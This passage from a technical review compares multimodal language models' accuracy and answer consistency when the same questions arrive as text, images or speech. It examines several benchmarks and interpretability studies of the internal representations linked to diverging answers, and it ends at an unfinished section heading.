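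The second problem is that models add connections that aren't in the image. In one graph, only two paths joined a pair of points, but Gemma-3 12B counted four because it had added three edges. Such errors were common where the border between two of the encoder's image patches ran close to a crossing of lines. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or rotating a molecule changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL models by about 3 points at most, so ordinary differences in drawing style probably aren't the cause.

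On the graph tasks, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 77% to 79% with the adjacency matrix alone and at least 99% when they also got the drawing, even though the matrix contains everything they need. A problem with the text version of one of the four tasks would fit this pattern, and it would also have lowered the agreement scores of the models at the top of the table.

### Why the two benchmarks give unrelated gaps

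Hua and colleagues compared eight models' scores on TokenSwap-Bench and *SEAM*. Scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated for text ($r = 0.811$) and for images ($r = 0.914$), but the gaps between text and image scores showed almost no correlation ($r = -0.028$).

Stronger models tend to do better on any test, so accuracies rise and fall together. Subtracting image accuracy from text accuracy removes most of the effect of general ability. The remaining difference reflects skill with a particular kind of input, along with random error, and the two benchmarks need different skills. TokenSwap-Bench depends on recognising everyday things, while *SEAM* depends on reading exact diagrams and coping with difficult text notations.

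*SEAM* and TokenSwap-Bench also differ in how far scores could fall before reaching chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B scored only 30% to 35% on *SEAM* with either text or images, close to guessing, so there was no room for a large gap. On TokenSwap-Bench, they scored 68% and 76% on text, which left room for a large drop. *SEAM* also averages over subjects where the gap runs in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini scored 4 points higher with images in chess and 39 points lower in graphs.

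Eight models are too few to establish that the gaps are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.72 to 0.69, so a fairly strong relation in either direction is possible. Leaving out Qwen2.5-VL-7B would change the correlation to −0.59, and leaving out InternVL2.5-8B instead would change it to 0.32. Adding GPT-5, which has scores on both benchmarks but isn't in the comparison, would change it to −0.32. All eight models are also non-reasoning models from 2025 or earlier.

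Hua and colleagues suggest that their benchmark captures a "more general aspect" of the gap because its images are more diverse. The near-zero correlation doesn't show which benchmark is more general, but it is a practical reason not to substitute one for the other. InternVL2.5-8B had a gap of −1.3 points on *SEAM* and 37.4 on TokenSwap-Bench, so a developer who tested it only on *SEAM*'s diagrams would have had no warning of its trouble with pictures of everyday things.

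## Do answers change when the content is heard?

Most models are less accurate when they hear a question than when they read it, but the size of the drop varies widely between models, languages and tasks. As with pictures, the comparison is cleaner when the audio has the same words as the text than when a sound replaces a word, such as a recording of a cello in place of the name "cello".

### The same factual questions in eight languages

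*CCFQA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 factual questions, such as which river is the largest in the United States, each written and spoken in eight languages, for a total of 14,400. Native speakers read the questions aloud in a clear, neutral voice and re-recorded any that Whisper transcribed poorly. The models had to answer in their own words, so they could gain little by guessing, and another language model judged the answers.

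The table gives accuracy in percent on the 1,000 test questions, first typed and then spoken. The last row is the published consistency score.

| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4 Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 → 74.7 | 60.3 → 58.5 | 54.4 → 31.3 | 28.7 → 56.5 | 26.7 → 41.4 |
| Mandarin | 63.6 → 36.6 | 53.2 → 53.5 | 40.5 → 31.5 | 13.4 → 25.3 | 18.1 → 39.6 |
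| Spanish | 76.3 → 57.1 | 43.7 → 37.2 | 39.9 → 24.6 | 16.6 → 37.7 | 12.8 → 23.2 |
| French | 73.7 → 40.4 | 39.7 → 25.7 | 37.2 → 19.2 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 13.9 → 15.3 |
| Japanese | 63.4 → 39.5 | 32.9 → 25.7 | 18.6 → 5.0 | 11.9 → 18.9 | 2.0 → 11.4 |
| Korean | 55.3 → 28.9 | 19.9 → 11.5 | 11.4 → 2.6 | 5.6 → 1.2 | 2.5 → 7.9 |
| Russian | 42.0 → 28.2 | 22.7 → 21.6 | 18.2 → 5.6 | 11.3 → 0.4 | 4.3 → 9.3 |
| Cantonese | 59.0 → 17.8 | 33.2 → 31.7 | 24.4 → 16.3 | 6.7 → 1.6 | 13.8 → 19.1 |
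| **Average** | 64.4 → 40.4 | 38.2 → 33.2 | 30.6 → 17.0 | 13.8 → 22.0 | 11.8 → 20.9 |
| **Consistency** | 62.7 | 90.3 | 55.6 | 62.7 | 56.5 |

Differences in training may explain part of the 24-point drop in the GPT-4o-mini column, because Du and colleagues gave the typed questions to GPT-4o-mini and the recordings to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini-Audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received both the typed questions and the recordings, lost only 5 points on average. It lost almost nothing in English and Mandarin but 14 points in French.

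Recordings that are hard to transcribe don't explain this pattern well. Whisper got 18.2% of the words wrong in Russian and 13.8% in French, yet Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell only 1 point in Russian. That score had less room to fall, though, because the model answered just 22.7% of the typed Russian questions correctly.

Phi-4 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni did better with speech than with text. The spoken questions contain no extra facts, so these models probably handled the typed prompts badly. The prompts included an instruction to answer without an explanation, and Du and colleagues note that some models had trouble following it.

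The consistency score is the lower of a model's two average accuracies divided by the higher, times 100, so it does not measure how often the answers match. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 both score 62.7, although one did better with typed questions and the other with spoken ones. The two GPT models had average accuracies of 64.4% and 40.4%, so they could have had the same result, right or wrong, on anywhere from 5% to 76% of the questions. The published score of 90.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B looks like a copying error, because its accuracies give 86.9 and 90.3 is its score for consistency between languages.

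The same ratio varies by language. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it ranges from 99 in Mandarin and 97 in English to 65 in French and 58 in Korean. For the GPT pair, it is 91 in English and 30 in Cantonese. English results alone are therefore a poor guide to how either system handles speech in other languages.

### How many individual answers change?

Two other comparisons counted results question by question, and both found many more changes than the averages suggest.

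*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,001 spoken questions from quiz videos in Telugu, a language of southern India. The model received each question as a recording and as a checked transcript, and a Gemini model graded its answers from 1 to 5. The average grade fell from 3.63 with text to 3.28 with speech. The grade was worse with speech on 21.2% of the questions and better on 13.1%, so it changed on about a third of them.

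Some of these changes could come from random variation in the answers or the grading. In a third condition, Gemini read transcripts from an automatic speech recogniser instead of the checked ones, and its grade changed on only 16.7% of the questions. That figure includes both random variation and the recogniser's mistakes, so random variation can explain at most about half of the changes seen with speech, unless answers to recordings vary more at random than answers to text.

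*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports a similar count for Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 English reasoning questions. The model answered 233 correctly only as text and 107 correctly only as speech. Accuracy was 12.6 points higher with text, but the outcome (right or wrong) changed on 34% of the questions. Each question has only two answers, so nearly every changed outcome is also a changed answer. Error consistency between text and speech, corrected for chance, is only about 0.25.

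### Misheard, or heard correctly and answered wrongly?

A model can answer a spoken question wrongly because it mishears a word. In Telugu, the words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. When Akkiraju and colleagues gave Gemini a typed question about the state fruit of Telangana, it correctly answered "mango", but when it heard the same question, it named Bathukamma, a festival in that state.

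As with pictured text, giving the same language model a transcript helps show how much of the loss comes from misperceiving the words, but here a separate speech recogniser writes the transcript. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports this comparison for Qwen2.5-Omni on two tests, with accuracy in percent.

| Test | Original text | Automatic transcript | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
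| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 72.7 | 67.4 | 59.9 |
| General knowledge (SpeechMMLU) | 73.5 | 59.2 | 70.2 |

On the reasoning questions, using a speech recogniser's transcript recovered 7.5 of the 12.8 points lost with speech. So for many of the recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni failed on, the recogniser could extract enough to answer the question, though Qwen2.5-Omni may itself have misheard the words.

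On the knowledge questions, accuracy was much worse with the transcript, even though Whisper's word error rate was only 3.3% in a check of 200 recordings. This is probably because a transcript can lose the layout of a multiple-choice question, such as the letters that mark the options. The researchers tried to restore these markers, but they caution that their comparison mixes transcription errors with changes in how the question is presented. A transcript that restores accuracy is therefore informative, but a failure to restore it could have several causes.

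Most of the loss on the reasoning questions came from one task, Web of Lies, in which the model has to follow a chain of claims about who lies and who tells the truth. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 89.6% with text but 52.0% with speech, about what guessing would give. On the other three tasks it lost 8.0, 3.2 and 0 points. If the model often misheard ordinary speech, it should have lost more on those tasks too. The model may have trouble keeping track of a long spoken chain, but mishearing could also explain the drop, because a single misheard name can break the chain.

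In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech models with transcript-based systems built on the same language model. One of the speech models was Ultravox, an open model that uses Llama 3.1 8B. When sorting news items by topic, Ultravox and Llama with a Whisper transcript nearly always agreed, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.93. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these joint errors, the transcript was correct. For example, both systems filed an item about iTunes selling a charity single under business instead of science and technology.

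If the transcript is correct and Llama still gives the wrong topic, it would presumably get the typed item wrong too. These errors therefore have nothing to do with speech, and the 81% should not be read as the share of speech errors that come from reasoning. A wrong answer to a spoken question means little until the same model has also answered the typed version. The share also depends on the task. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 66% of the joint errors involved a damaged transcript, because one missing "not" can reverse the meaning.

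Other models behave less like a transcript reader. On tasks where the words contain all the needed information, Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its transcript-based counterpart was between 0.54 and 0.85. Hearing the recording directly led to different answers but not to higher accuracy.

Tasks that require exact wording are especially vulnerable to mishearing. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni-30B, a newer omni model, in Persian. The model's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages fell only from 97.8% with text to 92.2% with audio. Its score for finding and copying names fell from 36.8 to 13.6, because a name with one wrong letter counts as a failure. But exact wording can't explain every large loss, since the model also fell from 59.4% to 40.2% on multiple-choice questions, which don't ask it to repeat any words.

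Training a model on speech can also weaken its handling of text, but this explains only part of the gap between the two. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied lost some accuracy on text after speech training, but that the gap between text and speech in the trained models was larger than this loss.

### Synthetic voices, human voices and noise

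Billa used six synthetic voices for the news and film-review questions, Du and colleagues recorded people reading aloud, and Akkiraju and colleagues took their questions from quiz videos. None of the three used both synthetic and human voices for the same questions, and the languages, models and tasks differ too. A larger loss in one study therefore doesn't show that its kind of voice is harder to understand. To test this, researchers would need to give one model the same questions in both kinds of voice.

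Spontaneous speech also brings casual wording, which can lower accuracy even in writing. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, adding only filler words to clean typed questions lowered a text model's accuracy, but removing the fillers from casually worded questions did not restore it. The looser wording itself must also lower accuracy, so filtering out every "um" before the question reaches the model would not solve the problem.

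Background noise can change which system is most accurate. Billa mixed the synthetic voices with the sound of several people talking, at volumes up to that of the question. At the loudest level, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while a system that used Whisper and a text model lost only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead on clean recordings to 5.6 points behind.

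A model can answer better from speech than from text when the voice itself carries information. On one set of questions where stress, intonation or emotion could affect the answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* attributes part of this difference to the format of the answers and part to the sound.

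### Voice assistants compared with text models

The largest published differences are between separate products. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote existing questions so that a synthetic voice could speak them. On 115 competition maths problems, OpenAI's text model GPT-5 scored 74.8% and its voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1%.

This 69-point difference depends mostly on which text model is used for comparison, so it does not measure the effect of hearing the problem. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI text model, scored only 10.4% on the same problems in writing, answering just five more problems correctly than GPT-realtime. Lin and colleagues deliberately used the most accurate text models and acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of modality.

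Lin and colleagues also built a system that transcribed the spoken problem, had GPT-5 solve it and had a second model speak the result. It scored 59.1% on the maths problems, so hearing a problem does not in itself prevent a system from solving it. They attribute most of the remaining 15.7-point loss to the model that put GPT-5's reasoning into speech. Their results are poor evidence about how one model treats matched inputs, but they are useful to someone choosing an assistant, since a voice product may reason much less well than a text product from the same company.

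### Text, images and sounds in every combination

*XModBench*, which appeared in October 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers more than spoken words. Each question has a context in one form and four options in another. The context might be the sound of a barking dog and the options four photographs, or the context might be a photograph and the options four recordings. Text, images (including silent video) and audio allow six such pairings, so the benchmark's 10,220 items yield 61,320 questions.

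The items cover five kinds of task:

- **Perception:** recognising activities, animals, scenes and musical instruments.
- **Spatial reasoning:** working out where things are or which way they are moving.
- **Temporal reasoning:** putting events in order or counting repetitions.
- **Language:** recognising words, translating between English and Chinese, and identifying emotions.
- **Outside knowledge:** identifying films, singers and kinds of music.

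The table gives accuracy in percent for the strongest model in the study, one of the strongest open models, and people.

| Context → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → image | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Audio → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → audio | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| Image → audio | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Audio → image | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |
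| **Average** | 70.6 | 58.6 | 91.5 |
| **Standard deviation** | 11.7 | 10.1 | 3.0 |

#### Modality disparity

To compare two forms, the researchers keep the third one fixed and swap the two being compared. For audio and text, the fixed form is images. They subtract the text score from the audio score, once with images as the options and once with images as the context, and add the two differences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives

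$$(58.9 - 79.8) + (60.8 - 88.6) = -20.9 - 27.8 = -48.7.$$

The published figure of −49 is the sum of two differences, so the model's average loss when audio replaces text is half as large, about 24 points. The *XModBench* abstract for ICLR also reports an average drop of over 20 points.

The same calculation gives an average loss of 16.5 points when audio replaces images and 7.9 points when images replace text. Audio is therefore the weakest form for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this benchmark. People also score an average of 4.8 points lower with audio than with text.

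The 24-point average combines very different results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss on each task and its accuracy in the two pairings of images and text.

| Task | Average loss when audio replaces text (points) | Image → text (%) | Text → image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 50.5 | 88.3 | 75.8 |
| Perception | 32.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| Language | 17.1 | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| Outside knowledge | 11.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
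| Temporal reasoning | 10.5 | 70.6 | 55.4 |

Much of the spatial loss may come from software that merges the left and right audio channels. In one task, the model has to name the left-to-right order of several musicians. A listener can tell the order only from differences between the channels, so a model that receives them merged could only guess. Guessing would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.8% when it heard the musicians and 95.2% when it saw them, with the answer options given as text both times.

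Gemini struggles mainly with sounds other than speech. It scored 97.2% at matching spoken words to their written form, compared with 99.5% for words in an image. For musical instruments, it scored 47.8% from the sound and 97.2% from the picture. It also made more mistakes with speech when the recordings were the answer options. It picked the right one of four spoken phrases 80.4% of the time, compared with 93.6% for four pictured phrases. The wrong options differed from the right one by only a word or two.

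*XModBench* suggests that models with audio encoders made for speech are weak at recognising other sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni is a counterexample. Its encoder was adapted from Whisper, a speech model, yet it named 69.4% of the instruments from their sound. The audio used in later training probably matters at least as much as the encoder's origin.

A photograph of a cello shows its size and shape, but a short recording of one may be hard to tell from a recording of a viola. Some of Gemini's loss could therefore come from differences in the material itself. This probably isn't the main cause, because people scored 92.9% on the perception tasks whether they matched a sound or an image to text. But there were only 10 participants per task and pairing, and the average could hide differences between particular sounds.

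#### Directional imbalance

The second measure compares a model's scores before and after the context and options swap formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6% with an image as the context and text as the options, and 79.8% with text as the context and images as the options, a difference of 8.8 points. The published wording is confusing because it describes a drop from text-to-image to image-to-text, although the model did better with the image as the context.

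The model may do worse with image options because they give it more chances to make a mistake, not because it links words to images less well than images to words. It has to interpret four images instead of one image and four short labels. Audio follows the same pattern, with 71.0% for one recording and four texts, compared with 64.4% for one text and four recordings. People also did better with one image than with four, by 3.8 points.

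Gemini's imbalance between images and text is only half a point in perception and outside knowledge, but 12 to 15 points in the other three kinds of task. In translation, the model scored 100% when the original sentence was an image and the possible translations were text, but 67.4% when the translations were images. The more likely cause is trouble comparing several detailed images that differ only slightly, since a general weakness in one direction should have lowered the perception scores too.

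#### Spread across the six pairings

The standard deviation in the table measures how much accuracy varies between pairings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 11.7, about four times the human value of 3.0, though people score above 90% in most pairings, which leaves them less room to vary. A low value can also result from guessing. PandaGPT, an older open model, has a standard deviation of only 0.5 because it scored about 25%, the chance level, in every pairing. Gemini's high value is informative because the model scores well above chance in every pairing.

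The spread and the other two measures compare average scores, as the accuracy gap does, so they can't show how many answers changed. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct name for the sound of a didgeridoo but then failed to choose the matching picture. Scores for each item would show how common such cases are.

In Omni×R, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost less accuracy when questions were spoken than when they were shown as images. On XModBench, the related Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 36 points on average when audio replaced text, but 11 when images did. The models differ, but the test material differs more. The MMLU-Pro questions in Omni×R keep the same words in every form, whereas XModBench consists largely of things that a model can see or hear. Whether audio or images are harder for a model therefore depends on what they have to convey.

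## What inside the model goes with diverging answers?

When an open model receives the same content in two forms, researchers can record the vectors it computes while producing each answer. Some groups have compared these vectors with the answers to see which patterns occur when the answers disagree. Others have also changed the vectors while the model was running to see whether the answer changed. A model's vectors contain much information that it may never use, so a pattern that predicts disagreement may not cause it.

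### The representation gap, from CLIP to language models

*Mind the Gap* traced the separate regions for images and text in CLIP to the state of its two encoders before training. According to van Sprang and colleagues' summary, each encoder's vectors start in their own narrow cone of directions, and the training objective keeps the cones apart. That objective rewards CLIP for placing a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, which it can do without moving one cone onto the other.

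In a multimodal language model, image and text vectors pass through the same network. Each layer, or processing step, computes a new vector for every position, so image and text vectors can start far apart and end close together, or the reverse. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) studied language models with added image input. According to van Sprang and colleagues, it found a positive correlation between performance on multimodal tasks and the cosine similarity of the image and text vectors. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

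Either widening or narrowing the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings can improve its results. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) narrowed the gap and improved performance by having the two encoders share parameters. But sharing parameters changes more than the distance between the embeddings, so the smaller gap may not have caused the improvement.

### Matching pictures to words

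Van Sprang and colleagues tested whether models with more similar image and text vectors also answer more consistently across formats on REST. They needed access to the vectors, so they could include only the open models, at most 11 of the 15. They took 1,000 samples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used each as the photograph, an image of the written label, and the typed label.

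For each form, they averaged the vectors of all its tokens within a layer. If $\bar{\mathbf{i}}_k$ is the average for picture $k$ and $\bar{\mathbf{t}}_j$ the average for word $j$, the best match for picture $k$ is the word with the highest cosine similarity:

$$y_k = \arg\max_j \frac{\bar{\mathbf{i}}_k \cdot \bar{\mathbf{t}}_j}{\|\bar{\mathbf{i}}_k\| \, \|\bar{\mathbf{t}}_j\|}.$$

The matching score is the share of pictures whose best match is their own label. Van Sprang and colleagues also computed it from words to pictures, and kept each model's highest score across its layers.

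Models with higher matching scores tended to give the same answer across formats more often on REST. Images of written labels matched the typed words better than photographs did, which fits the finding that models perform better with an image of a word than with a picture of what the word names.

The abstract of the REST paper suggests an explanation: models reason inconsistently when text and image vectors occupy distinct regions. But the matching score doesn't measure whether they do. Suppose that the image and text vectors for thing $k$ are

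$$\mathbf{i}_k = \mathbf{c}_k + 3\mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{t}_k = \mathbf{c}_k + 3\mathbf{w},$$

where $\mathbf{c}_k$ stands for the content, $\mathbf{p}$ marks every picture and $\mathbf{w}$ marks every word. If all these components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with its own label and 0 with every other label. The matching score is then 100%, although the pictures and words lie in completely separate regions. The correlation therefore concerns how well a model pairs up matching content and not how far apart it keeps the two forms.

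General ability could also produce the correlation. A weak model recognises fewer photographs, so it matches fewer of them to words. It also solves fewer of REST's questions, which lowers its agreement. Van Sprang and colleagues found that agreement on REST generally rises with scores on MMMU, a widely used test with pictures. Correcting each model's agreement for its accuracy would show whether matching explains any of the remaining differences between models.

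They leave the question of cause open. To test it, they propose making a model's image and text vectors more similar and checking whether its answers to the two formats agree more often.

### Matching sounds to words

Xiang and colleagues built their own speech models, which let them follow the vectors through training. They connected Whisper's encoder to four language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model both by updating all its parameters and with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Speech training lowered the models' text scores by an average of 8.8 points, and the accuracy gap between text and speech averaged 16.5 points.

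For each question, Xiang and colleagues compared the average vector of the recording with that of the typed version. In deeper layers, both the cosine similarity and the distance between the vectors increased. This is possible because vectors can grow longer as their directions become more similar.

They also compared the two versions word by word. A recording enters the language model as a series of frames, each covering a short stretch of sound. For every text token, they found the most similar frame, and they averaged these similarities over all $T$ tokens and $L$ layers:

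$$\text{alignment path score} = \frac{1}{L\,T} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \max_i \cos\left(\mathbf{s}_{l,i}, \mathbf{t}_{l,j}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{s}_{l,i}$ is the vector of frame $i$ in layer $l$ and $\mathbf{t}_{l,j}$ that of token $j$. The best-matching frames followed almost the same order as the words, with an average rank correlation of 0.85.

In the LoRA models, this word-by-word score accounted for 81% of the variation in the accuracy gap ($R^2 = 0.81$), compared with 75% for the simpler average. In the models with all parameters trained, the simpler average accounted for only 39%, and the word-by-word score accounted for about as little.

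Each data point in these correlations is a model at one moment in its training. As training continues, a model gets better at speech, its gap shrinks and its vectors become more similar, so similarity and the gap would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The gap for the LoRA-trained Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 40.9 to 19.0 points between its first and last saved versions.

A smaller gap between text and speech scores doesn't always mean better speech performance. Training all parameters of Qwen2.5-7B left a gap of only 10.9 points, but the model scored 48.3% on speech, compared with 51.0% for the LoRA version. The fully trained model's gap was smaller because it had lost more of its ability on text.

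#### Rotating the speech vectors

To test whether the relationship was causal, Xiang and colleagues changed the speech vectors as the models answered spoken factual questions. In one intervention, they rotated a frame's vector to match the direction of the matching text token's vector. In another, they kept the frame vector's direction but changed its length to match the token's vector. They applied these changes either to the three worst-aligned frames or to every frame matched to a token. The table gives accuracy in percent.

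| Model | Text | Speech | Rotate 3 | Rotate all | Resize 3 | Resize all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all parameters | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all parameters | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.8 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 |

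In the four models that Xiang and colleagues trained, rotation raised accuracy in five of eight cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in two. For the LoRA models with three rotated frames, they report relative gains of 7.52% and 4.19%, which are increases of 3.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Resizing usually lowered accuracy. One model, when asked aloud for the biggest wasp, described the Great Barrier Reef.

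Rotation uses the typed version of the same question, so it gives the model part of the text. When one model heard a question about the language of Brittany, it answered about Britain, but after the rotation it correctly named Breton. Making speech vectors more like text vectors can improve answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rotation corrected a poor alignment between sound and meaning or just supplied a word that the model had misheard.

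### Similar in the middle layers, different near the end

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* followed spoken and typed questions through the layers of four existing speech models. Its measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares patterns within a question. If the vector for one word resembles that for another word in the typed version, the corresponding sounds should resemble each other in the spoken version. With $X$ and $Y$ as the speech and text vectors at matching positions,

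$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH, HLH\rangle}{\|HKH\| \, \|HLH\|}, \qquad K = XX^\top, \; L = YY^\top,$$

where $K$ and $L$ contain the similarities between all pairs of positions and $H$ subtracts the average. Identical patterns give a score of 1.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the speech vectors resembled no text layer at first, became similar to several text layers in the middle of the network, and mostly stayed close to the same few text layers near the end. The similarity in the middle was much lower when the researchers shuffled the text positions, so it depends on the right sounds lining up with the right words. The evidence that a spoken question resembles its own typed version more than another question is weaker. When the researchers used one vector per question and compared matching questions with mismatched ones, only one of four combinations of model and test met all their criteria.

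To see how Qwen2.5-Omni's answer formed, the researchers took the vector it was about to answer from at each layer and applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for possible next words. They then subtracted the probability of the competing answer from that of the correct one. Over the last six layers, this margin was 0.135 higher for text on the reasoning questions that the model had solved only as text, and 0.230 higher for speech on those it had solved only as speech.

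The direction of this result is almost guaranteed. The researchers grouped the questions by which form had led to the right answer, and a model that answers correctly must usually favour the correct answer by its last layer. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish a cause. The timing is more informative, since the margins separate only after the middle layers. But the timing is also uncertain, because the model's final step may fail to decode an answer that earlier layers represent in another format.

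#### Changing what the model attends to

Qwen2.5-Omni also spreads its attention more widely over speech. (Attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to a new vector.) In the late layers, 90% of its attention typically covered 3.7 times as many tokens with speech as with text, partly because a recording has more tokens. The spread was about the same for spoken questions it got right and wrong, so it can't explain why particular questions failed.

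*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* then concentrated the late attention on fewer parts of the recording, without changing the recording or its total share of attention. The model had to answer X or Y, and the researchers measured the gap between its scores for the two letters. The gap grew in all four versions of the test, by 0.008 to 0.033 logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. The largest increase would move a probability of 50% by less than one percentage point.

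The edit made the model slightly more decisive, but not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers swapped the meanings of X and Y for spoken questions, the model kept its original choice only 60% or 74% of the time, depending on the order of the instructions. With choices this unstable, it is hard to interpret any change as an improvement. The researchers also used the matching typed question to guide the model's attention over the speech, but this did not bring its output measurably closer to its output for text.

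### Do the two speech studies conflict?

The main findings of Xiang and colleagues and *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* are compatible. Xiang and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and found smaller gaps in those with more similar speech and text vectors. *Geometric Alignment* examined individual questions within finished models and found that similar vectors in the middle layers did not guarantee the same answer. Similar vectors could help a model without being enough to make its answers consistent.

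The results do conflict with a stronger claim by Xiang and colleagues, that word-by-word alignment is "the key mechanism" of speech understanding in these models. If it were, a model should rarely answer the spoken and written versions of a question differently when their vectors are similar.

Their descriptions of Qwen2-Audio also seem to contradict each other. Xiang and colleagues found that its speech and text vectors became more similar with depth, as in their own models. *Geometric Alignment* found only weak similarity and no clear rise in the middle layers. The different measures, cosine similarity and CKA, could explain this. If deep layers add the same large component to every vector, the cosine similarity between any two questions will be high, even unrelated ones. CKA subtracts the average, which removes this component. Measuring the cosine similarity for mismatched questions would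 show how much of the rise comes from this component.

Weak alignment also doesn't always come with a large loss. Qwen2-Audio lost 43 points on general-knowledge questions when they were spoken, but only 2 on reasoning questions. The reasoning questions have two possible answers, and the model scored close to chance on them in both text and speech, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### Finding the answer and predicting the disagreement

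Cho and Park separated the part of a vector that expresses the model's answer from the rest. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on 1,350 items about outside knowledge and 465 about spatial reasoning from XModBench, presenting each item once as audio and once as an image. The models gave different answers to the two versions on 23% to 70% of the items, depending on the model and task. The models had to choose a letter from A to D immediately, so the study doesn't address whether they reason less about one form than the other.

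#### The three-dimensional answer subspace

Cho and Park trained a probe to predict the model's chosen letter from its vector just before it answered. The probe learned one direction for scoring each of the four letters. Only the differences between the scores matter, so the directions span three dimensions, which Cho and Park call the Answer Subspace. A choice between two letters would need one dimension, with A at one end and B at the other.

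In the final layer, the probe recovered the letter 93.7% to 99.7% of the time. Cho and Park then rearranged the options, so that option A's content might appear under C. The probe still matched the model's new choice at least 94.8% of the time in every condition. When the model kept its old letter instead of following the content, the probe matched that letter at least 89.5% of the time. The subspace therefore encodes the letter the model is about to give, whether or not it is right.

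#### The two-dimensional disagreement subspace

Next, Cho and Park removed the Answer Subspace from each vector and trained another probe on what remained. For each item, this probe took the audio vector, the image vector and the difference between them, and predicted whether the two answers differed. Its balanced accuracy was 66% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Two dimensions were enough for nearly the same result. With only the Answer Subspace as input, the probe reached 50% to 65%.

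Cho and Park conclude that the information predicting disagreement lies mainly outside the Answer Subspace. This is true only for a linear probe, which adds up weighted coordinates and so can't check whether two letters are the same. If the audio letter contributes a score $f$ and the image letter a score $g$, then

$$[f(A)+g(B)] + [f(B)+g(A)] = [f(A)+g(A)] + [f(B)+g(B)].$$

The two mismatched pairs always have the same total score as the two matched pairs, so the probe can't score both mismatches higher than both matches. Given the first probe's accuracy, reading the two letters from the Answer Subspace and comparing them would be right for at least about 89% of items in every condition. The Answer Subspace therefore contains far more information about disagreement than the outside directions do, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

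#### What the disagreement signal might be

The outside directions do not simply record whether the input was audio or an image. Another probe told the two forms apart perfectly in all three models, so each has a representation gap at this point. But the direction that separates the forms was almost at right angles to the disagreement subspace, and subtracting the average difference between audio and image vectors changed the disagreement probe's accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

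A more likely possibility is that the probe detects difficult items. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any small change in the input. Cho and Park acknowledge that difficulty or ambiguity may explain part of the signal, and their test with rearranged options suggests that the models were often unsure. Gemma-4-E4B chose the option with the same content in only 37% of the spatial cases and 63% of the knowledge cases, even though the audio or image had not changed. Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 92% of the knowledge cases and also had the lowest rate of disagreement between audio and images.

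One could separate a question's difficulty from the effect of its form by comparing the probe with a simple measure of the model's confidence, or by testing whether the probe also predicts which answers change when the options are reordered. The probe has little practical use as a warning because it requires the vectors from both runs, and by then the two answers can be compared directly.

### Moving the answer

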